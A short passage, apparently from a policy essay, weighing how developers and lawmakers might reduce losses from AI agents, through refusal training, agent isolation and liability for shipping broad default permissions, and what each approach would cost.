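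Model developers might respond by training their models to refuse more risky actions, or by requiring agent makers to isolate their agents as a condition of using the models. The second response would put pressure on the people who choose the defaults. Lawmakers could do this directly by making whoever ships an agent liable for losses that a narrower default would have prevented, and requiring them to prove how the loss happened, as American banks had to. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a free project run by volunteers, and it might lead cautious companies to withdraw useful features. It would have less effect on a company that already isolates its agent and asks only for the access each task needs.
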